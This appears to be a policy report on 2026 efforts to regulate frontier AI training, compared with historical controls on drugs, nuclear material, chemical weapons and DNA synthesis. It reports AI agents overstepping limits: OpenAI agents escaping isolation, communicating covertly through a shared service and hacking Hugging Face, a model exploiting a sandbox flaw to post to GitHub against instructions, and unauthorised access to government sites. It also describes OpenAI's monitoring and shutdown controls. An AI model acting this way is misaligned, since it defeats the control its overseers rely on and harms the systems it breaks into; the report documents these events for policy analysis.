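On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. The United States already restricted shipments of such chips to China and some other countries, but a company there could get around this by renting the same chips in a third country's data centre and using them over the internet. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brings controls on remote use closer to those on shipments. The rule is a published regulation that applies generally, unlike a private letter to one company, but it may still face the same question about whether remote use counts as an export.

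The measures of 2026 reach different stages:

| Measure | Stage | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Before release | Nothing by law; developers of closed models may submit them for testing | Framework unpublished in mid-October |
| Letter of 12 June | Access, after release | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreigners | Withdrawn 30 June |
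| GPT-5.6 preview | Release | Nothing by law; OpenAI limited its customers at the government's request | Cleared for broad release 8 July |
| Remote-access rule | Inputs | Remote use of advanced chips to get around export limits | Issued 15 November |

None of these measures limits how an American company trains a model. The order lets a developer consult the NSA about a model under development, but the developer can train it whatever the NSA says. The June letter affected development only indirectly, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 without a licence until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. A company can also use an unreleased model internally, so a review before release would not stop agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face.

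The chip rule applies furthest upstream, since developers need chips before they can train a model, but it targets foreign developers. This fits the idea that rivalry favours upstream control when the rule denies a rival the technology. The June letter, which officials abandoned after 18 days, is a partial counterexample because it took a leading model away from American users without restricting Chinese developers.

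## Pauses, incidents and proposals to control AI training in 2026

The government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 applied to finished models. But when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a model the company had no plans to release did most of the hacking. OpenAI paused part of its training that summer and again in September. By the end of November, two members of Congress wanted to ban some kinds of AI before anyone built them, and OpenAI was asking its competitors to agree on limits.

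### Why attention moved to training and internal use

Before developers release a new model, their staff use it to write code and run experiments, and some of that work goes into the model's successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building the next version of themselves. Laboratories also sometimes run models on a larger scale than the public can. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to a 2026 Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*.

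In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the work down. Unlike the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, the employees did not stop their own experiments. They argued that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

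A review before release would come too late to prevent this, because a model can speed up research from the day staff start using it. Such a review would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face hack.

### Incidents inside the laboratories

OpenAI's July incident, which the company later called a "warning shot", began as a test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models bypassed the controls isolating them and compromised part of OpenAI's research network. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they left messages for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet through it. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began handling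 the matter as a security incident the next day.

A smaller case shows how an agent can break out while doing ordinary work. OpenAI asked a model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, its internal messaging service. The public instructions for the task asked for results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions, spent an hour finding a flaw in its *sandbox* (the isolated environment it was meant to stay in) and posted its results on GitHub. It had no harmful aim, but it got around a security barrier to finish the task.

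Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing after the company accidentally gave them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had entered government websites without permission. One breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

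### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff did smaller runs and watched how the models behaved.

The reasons for the pause were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whatever the plans for its release. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

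OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The investigators rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals.

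The second pause followed a minor breach. On 20 September, an agent being trained on a search task used a misconfigured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work, much longer than the August procedure seems to allow. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to internet access.

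During that pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

### The safeguards that followed

On 18 November OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, they divide a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move.

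Frontier training now runs without an internet connection. OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, so that staff can find weak points first. A central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the system does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to give it.

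Internal use is harder to contain because employees need a useful model, so their versions can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on the model behaving well, although it accepts that during training good behaviour is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm without isolation.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI concedes that a rigorous safety case is harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

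Anthropic also tightened its controls. It moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, cut off most outgoing internet traffic and built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, according to Fortune (2026).

These are upstream controls, and they reach further into development than any American law on AI. But the companies wrote them and can change them. OpenAI's management can also reject the advice of its safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. The pauses applied only to OpenAI, whereas the Berg letter had asked every laboratory in the world to wait.

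### Outside assessors inside the companies

Both companies have begun to let outsiders check some of this work. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the company can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

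METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers know that an outsider saw the evidence, but they can check little of it themselves.

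Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing a better training method would speed up the race that the assessment was meant to monitor. A government inspector could see such material without publishing it. METR, by contrast, has access because Anthropic agreed to give it.

Anthropic has also started to publish its own figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A regulator could compare developers if the others published these figures too and all of them counted in the same way.

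### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching federal proposal on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would do four things:

- ban *superintelligence*, meaning AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules;
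- require companies to send the department their plans before developing a model;
- require the department's approval before a model's public release.

The last two duties resemble the American drug law of 1962, under which a company files its plan before human trials and needs approval before sale. Requiring approval before release would not prevent an incident like the one in July, because the main model involved was never meant for the public. The duty to file plans would cover such a model, so the department's power to reject or change a plan would matter more than its power over release.

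The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs.

Other proposals would interfere less with training or are less developed. The draft Great American AI Act would give auditors a role in checking developers. How much this would restrict training depends on the standard the auditors apply. If they check a company against its own safety plan, as in Illinois, the company still decides what it may train. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State has put forward a framework for federal AI policy.

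None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027 and have to be reintroduced. The Democrats won the November midterm elections, which may help Sanders and Casar get a hearing, but President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

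### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

The companies' own proposal for controlling training does not require a new law. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he also wanted developers to test models the same way and check each other's safety claims.

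Pachocki's main measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A model that typically gives the correct fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8. Each drop came with new skills, from fluent conversation to expert hacking and results on open problems in mathematics.

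The measure has advantages for anyone who wants to regulate training. A model can reach the top score on an ordinary test, which then can't measure further progress, but text prediction has kept improving along with other abilities. A developer can also measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and before most of the model's practice on tasks. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought the measure was a better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

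Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They would base the first limit on whether people could still monitor what models do, but they did not say where that limit was. They also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke its promise, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

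Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, welcoming the data and offering to work on shared measures, but he found three faults with loss as the basis for a limit. First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

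The second fault is that developers could easily cheat this limit by making a model look worse than it is. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training to raise the loss without weakening the finished model, at almost no cost.

His third objection is that companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods.

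Kaplan would keep loss as one measure alongside the more direct ones that Anthropic favours, and Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against making perplexity the main measure, because a limit that stops the weaker model first does not track danger. Caputo (2025) had already warned, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as developers were turning to other methods.

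Even a good measure would need every leading developer to accept it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get that agreement. OpenAI expects companies to need some outside help, and its paper on democratic governance calls for governments to change developers' incentives and help monitor them. It has promised to publish detailed proposals on pacing soon.

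### Undefined terms and established companies

Critics of controls on training can point out that it is unclear what the controls would cover. A ban on AI that exceeds human thinking across domains leaves open how many domains count, and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. Controls on AI that deceives people could cover a model that bluffs at poker, and controls on AI that modifies its own functions could arguably cover a coding agent that edits its own settings. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach" than the Sanders and Casar bill.

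Supporters can answer that Congress often sets a broad aim and leaves the details to an agency. The drug law of 1962 required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and the FDA had to work out what that meant for each drug. The Sanders and Casar bill would give its new department a scientific board to settle such details. This answer is weaker for the pause, which would begin before the department had written any rules. Companies would need to know from the first day which AI counted as "advanced".

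Controls could also favour the leading companies. A large developer can afford safety reviews, lawyers and a 20% addition to its computing costs more easily than a new competitor, and stricter drug rules concentrated innovation in large firms. A limit on capability would favour the leaders less clearly, because it would stop them first and let others catch up. Rules that covered only the most capable models would also put little burden on small companies. The advantage to incumbents is more worrying if they choose the measure and the limits themselves, which is one reason to involve a public body.

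### China as an objection and as a possible partner

President Trump's main objection is that the United States is in a race with China. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and opposed what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one.

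The objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. If Chinese models are only about 90 days behind, two weeks is about a sixth of the American lead. OpenAI's pauses also did not stop all of its work. A pause that lasted until Congress created a department and the department wrote its rules would very probably outlast the lead.

Sanders's answer was to urge Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping, who was in Washington that week. The bill would also direct the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* said that controls would work only if they were international, and that bad controls could make things worse.

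Chinese officials have shown some interest in safety. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The life cycle should include training as well as use. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

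These statements weaken the claim that China would never restrain its developers, but they are not an offer to pause. Standards that China writes for its own companies would give American officials no way to check what those companies train, and the life-cycle standards were still a plan in November.

### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) object to the emphasis on superintelligence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it is. They accept that AI may automate AI research but do not assume that superintelligence must follow, and they see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. They want governments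 to reform institutions, and they consider *societal resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

Resilience has the advantage of working against models from any source. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer from a criminal using a stolen model or a Chinese open-weight model, and from an agent that has escaped from a laboratory. Protecting the hospital also doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. OpenAI similarly argues for giving defenders advanced AI now, while they may still have an advantage over attackers.

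The usual reply is that resilience takes time. Old software can stay in use for many years, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the option of slowing AI partly to give society time to develop security measures. Resilience also does little against a harm that nobody could recover from. Kapoor and colleagues are right that a limit on training would leave hospitals and power stations just as exposed to existing models, so a government that limited training would still need to do most of what they recommend.

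### American public opinion

In a poll AP-NORC published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

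These figures suggest that a politician would take little risk by proposing to slow AI down. They are weaker evidence of support for any particular bill. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs, schools or fraud, and may prefer rules on those uses to a ban on training. Respondents also gave up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast, and neither question included a tradeoff between a slower pace and delayed medical treatments or a Chinese lead.

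## Which conditions the cases share, and whether frontier AI meets them

By December 2026, AI agents had hacked an outside company, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for ways to slow AI development, and most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The United States still had no law limiting how a company trains a model, and the six historical cases help explain why.

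The table marks each of the seven conditions as present, partial or absent. The nuclear row covers the export rules that followed India's 1974 test, because the 1946 plan for international control was never adopted. The AI row covers binding limits on training, which would go further than the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Rivalry can help or hinder a rule, so in the rivalry column "present" means the rule also bound the rival or denied it the technology, and "absent" means it bound only the government's own side.

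| Case | Triggering event | Failure of use rules | Control point | Insider warning | Ready proposal | Acceptable cost | Favourable rivalry | Did the control last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Nuclear material | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Yes, with exceptions |
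| Recombinant DNA | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Partial | Relaxed as evidence came in |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Partial | Present | Yes, and governments tightened it |
| Cryptography | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Mostly lifted by 2000 |
| Gain-of-function research | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Replaced several times; the 2026 ban is too new to judge |
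| Frontier AI (limits on training) | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent | No binding limit yet |

### Entries that are open to dispute

The marks for whether use rules failed depend on how much evidence people had at the time. Damages paid after the sulfanilamide deaths could not undo them, and CFC use grew again after the spray-can ban. The feared harm from recombinant DNA would have come before anyone used a product, but nobody knew whether it would happen. The 2014 laboratory accidents showed that containment can fail, but none of them involved a gain-of-function experiment. American law clearly couldn't stop a foreign army from using a good cipher, but officials kept most of their evidence about the damage secret, so cryptography also gets "partial".

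Frontier AI gets "present" because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the main model involved had any customers. A sceptic could argue for "partial", since computer crime law and liability also apply to a developer whose agents break into someone else's network. That would justify "partial" for a break-in if the company can pay for the damage, but these laws would not help much with a harm too large to compensate.

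The CFC case had no insider warnings because Molina and Rowland, who warned about the chemicals, studied the atmosphere and did not make CFCs. In cryptography, the warnings came from the NSA, and most researchers objected to control.

Frontier AI only partly meets the condition of having a ready proposal, although Congress and the states have produced many drafts. In 1938, supporters of the drug bill could add a section on new drugs within months because an official can usually tell when a company wants to sell a new medicine. There is no agreement yet on how to tell which training runs are dangerous. Compute thresholds miss efficient models, and Anthropic's figures show that a limit on how well a model predicts text can stop the weaker of two models first.

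Frontier AI partly meets the cost condition, because the cost depends so much on the rule. OpenAI carried out two short pauses and accepted the extra computing cost of closer monitoring. A pause lasting until a new federal department had written its rules would cost every developer far more. AI does not meet the rivalry condition, because an American limit on training would not bind Chinese developers. Rivalry does support the export rules on chips, which deny China the technology, but those rules do not limit American training.

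### What starts a shift and what makes it last

Every historical case had a triggering event, but only the American drug laws were triggered by deaths and injuries. The other triggers were a test explosion in a desert, a talk at a scientific meeting, a measurement of ozone over Antarctica, a paper on public-key encryption and two studies of flu in ferrets. A convincing demonstration can therefore be enough to start a shift. A trigger does not guarantee that controls will last, however, since those on cryptography collapsed.

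Having a proposal ready mainly affected how quickly rules followed. Exporting countries published their list of nuclear equipment within months of India's nuclear test because a committee was already drafting it. The biologists had no draft in 1973 and took three years to get detailed rules. The nuclear inspectors who had missed Iraq's secret plants got new powers after six years.

Two conditions separate the controls that lasted from the others. In the cases where controls lasted (medicines, nuclear material and CFCs), rules on use had visibly failed and regulators had a strong control point. In the other three historical cases, both conditions were only partly met. A plausible reason is that a record of failure gives officials grounds to refuse when an industry later asks them to remove a rule, and a control point lets them enforce the rule without watching everyone.

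Low cost seems to matter less than expected. The 1962 drug law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug but survived, partly because large companies could afford it and their competitors faced the same rule. In cryptography, the cost fell on American exporters while foreign companies sold the same products without restriction, and opposition grew as the internet spread.

A control that lasts longer is not necessarily better. A precautionary rule should be relaxed when evidence suggests that most of the work it covers is safe, as NIH did with its recombinant DNA rules.

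If the pattern in these cases holds, frontier AI already meets the conditions for regulation to start shifting from uses to development. Whether a limit on training would last depends more on the control point and on whether China accepts a similar limit.

### Chemical weapons: a ban on production without a strong control point

Chemical weapons are a useful check because their regulation also moved from use to production. Gas killed nearly 100,000 people in the First World War, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep developing, making and storing them. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which in effect made the protocol a promise not to use gas first, according to the nonprofit NTI.

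The delegates in Geneva had considered a stricter rule. During negotiations on an arms trade treaty, the American delegate, Senator Theodore Burton, proposed banning exports of poison gas. A technical committee consulted chemists and found that everyday industries used all the necessary materials. An export ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry defenceless against those that had one. The committee unanimously rejected the export ban and recommended a universal ban on use instead, according to The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). The delegates thus chose a use rule because they could find no workable control point.

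That problem still existed in 1993, when governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step, and the United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). The convention nevertheless bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them.

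Several other things had changed. Iraq's large-scale use of gas in its war with Iran showed that the 1925 rule could not prevent chemical warfare. Walker, an arms control specialist, dates the start of serious negotiations to April 1984, when the United States presented a draft treaty one month after a UN report on the Iraqi attacks. The end of the Cold War then made it easier for the two largest owners of chemical weapons to cooperate. In 1990 they agreed to destroy stocks and stop production. Iraq's threats during the 1991 Gulf War made a treaty more urgent.

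Industry had also changed sides. After the First World War, American manufacturers had successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later persuaded them that military work could ruin their reputation. By 1978 they no longer made chemical weapons, and their trade association decided it would do better to help write a treaty than have one imposed on it. In 1989 representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported.

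Companies even asked for wider inspections. In 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random checks at every plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Checking only the plants that already made suspect chemicals would have put most of the burden on Western firms. The US government favoured the proposal at first, then worried about exposing sensitive military sites. The negotiators widened the inspections, but by less than industry wanted.

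The resulting system concentrates on the most dangerous substances. A plant must report making more than 100 grams a year of a warfare agent, while for old agents and ingredients with large commercial uses, reporting starts at 30 tonnes.

Although the treaty controls production, it still defines a weapon partly by its purpose. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's treaty authority (NACWC), a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A pen factory may hold a large stock of thiodiglycol, but a country with no such factory would have trouble explaining the same stock. The definition also covers poisons not yet invented. India's 1974 nuclear test showed how weak a promise about purpose can be, but under this treaty inspectors can compare the promise with the quantity held.

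The convention has lasted. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* reports that it had 193 members by April 2024. It also reports that in July 2023 the convention's inspectors certified the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes held by eight countries. Undeclared weapons are harder to deal with, and people in Syria have suffered gas attacks since the convention came into force.

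The chemical weapons ban is evidence that a strong control point isn't essential. Existing weapons were easy enough to count because a few governments held most of them. Factories were harder to count, but inspectors could cover them because industry cooperated and every member accepted the same obligations. This suggests that broad agreement could partly make up for a weak control point in AI. However, AI companies would have to limit their main business, whereas chemical companies were giving up one they had already left.

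### Facial recognition: strong alarm and rules on use

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with stored pictures. A concrete triggering event came in January 2020, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a program wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. That June, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell the software to American police for the time being.

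The rules that followed mostly cover use. San Francisco had already barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. The EU's AI Act restricts police from identifying people in public places in real time, with exceptions such as searching for missing people. Some rules apply earlier, to data collection. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and the AI Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. But no major government requires a licence to develop the software.

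The table's two main conditions for lasting control are weak here. Many companies and universities can build a face-matching program, so there is no obvious control point. Rules on use also have a reasonable chance of working, because the most worrying users are police forces, which a city council can order to stop. Because the same kind of program also unlocks phones, controlling its development would burden millions of harmless users to reach a few harmful ones.

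### DNA orders: a control point without a general law

Commercial DNA synthesis companies make custom DNA that biologists order online. Someone could assemble a dangerous virus from the right pieces, but the companies can check each order against known dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. They are a clear control point because there are a limited number of them.

American law does not yet require every supplier to run these checks. ARI, an advocacy group, reports (2026) that in recent tests several American companies were willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions. Leading suppliers already run the checks and want a rule that binds their less careful competitors.

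On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that for the first time requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must check both orders and customers. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*. Like NIH's 1976 rules, the policy is a condition of federal funding, so it does not cover private buyers who receive none.

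Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but told *Science* that someone could still avoid screening, which starts at 50 base pairs (units of DNA), by ordering many shorter pieces from different suppliers and joining them. The policy also applies only to new benchtop machines, and laboratories already own many older ones. Every machine that makes DNA on site weakens screening that depends on orders going through a supplier. Drew Endy of Stanford University still called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

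Only Congress can extend DNA screening requirements beyond federal grantees, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have the Commerce Department write the rules. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* reports that the bill covers all suppliers that sell to American customers and provides for audits and test orders. It also lists two other bills on screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found support in both parties and in industry, but identified gridlock in Congress as an obstacle. A rule on sales to Americans would also bind foreign companies, so rivalry with them should help the case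 for it.

Screening therefore has a control point, ready proposals, a tolerable cost and favourable rivalry. The most obvious missing condition is a public shock from an attack or accident involving purchased DNA. Worry that AI will make dangerous germs easier to produce was enough to bring about an executive policy but, so far, not a law.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if this ambitious goal were met, a determined buyer would need to find only one of the remaining suppliers.

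### Mirror bacteria: a warning by itself

Many of the molecules in living things can take either of two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not stop one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making such cells, urged others not to make them. Nobody could yet make one, and the group thought it would take at least a decade.

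The warning led to international meetings and calls for a ban, but by the end of 2025 it had not produced a national law specifically on mirror bacteria. Broader rules may cover some of the work. For example, the American gain-of-function policy of July 2026 applies to any biological agent if an experiment could produce one of the seven dangerous outcomes the policy lists.

Scientists would lose fairly little by giving up mirror bacteria. No company sells them, and researchers can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making a living cell. When there is so little to lose, a warning from insiders may be enough to discourage research, much as the Berg letter was in 1974. Such a warning is less effective when people expect large gains from continuing.

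In human embryo editing, for example, scientists called in 2015 for a halt to changing human DNA in ways that children would inherit until there was agreement on safety and ethics. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years, but other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped it, as Vermeer recounts. When scientists called for another moratorium in 2019, many of their leading colleagues disagreed.

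The best-known public call to pause AI was less successful. In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Vermeer notes that even many of the signatories ignored it. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI employees in 2026, asked governments to help, a more realistic request because the employees' own companies were competing.

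### Limits of the comparison

Six historical cases are too few to establish which of seven conditions matter. With three possible marks in each column, there are 3<sup>7</sup>, or 2,187, possible rows, and several explanations could fit the six cases equally well. Knowing that a control lasted also makes it easy to mark its control point as strong. The "partial" mark makes this worse, since it can be given to almost any case that doesn't fit.

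Selection is a larger problem, because all six cases involve an upstream control that a government adopted or seriously attempted. The presence of a trigger in all six might mean only that dramatic events are common, including among technologies without upstream controls. The right comparison would include many technologies that alarmed people but stayed under use rules. Facial recognition is one, and DNA synthesis is a partial one, but two examples chosen because they are interesting are not a fair sample.

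The cases are also mostly American. Grant conditions are a convenient way to control research in a country where the federal government funds much of it and Congress is often deadlocked. Britain used its workplace safety law to cover private recombinant DNA laboratories, and the EU regulated genetically modified organisms based on how developers made them. A list of conditions drawn from European or Chinese cases might give more weight to a government's existing legal powers.

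Finally, the cases influenced each other, so the six provide less evidence than six independent cases would. The NSA hoped for a cryptography law like the one on atomic secrets, and the biologists' halt of 1974 was a model for the flu researchers of 2012. The table can be used to identify what a proposal lacks, but not to estimate how likely the proposal is to succeed.

### Other comparisons between AI and earlier technologies

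Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for RAND, an American research organisation. The comparison uses fewer conditions and asks mainly what each technology is like:

| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Dual use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Has equipment or material to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
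| Internet | No | Yes | Less so as time passes | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The "no" on dual use for genetic engineering refers to the 1970s. The dispute over bird flu experiments would justify a "yes" today.

Vermeer thinks the best precedent for AI depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and countable equipment, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit it. If AI turns out to pose little danger, governments could fund it and leave most standards to engineers, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer prefers the shared norms of the early genetic engineers to the US government's approach to encryption. Vermeer warns that officials who try to control the spread of software, including model weights, can end up fighting their own industry without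 stopping determined users.

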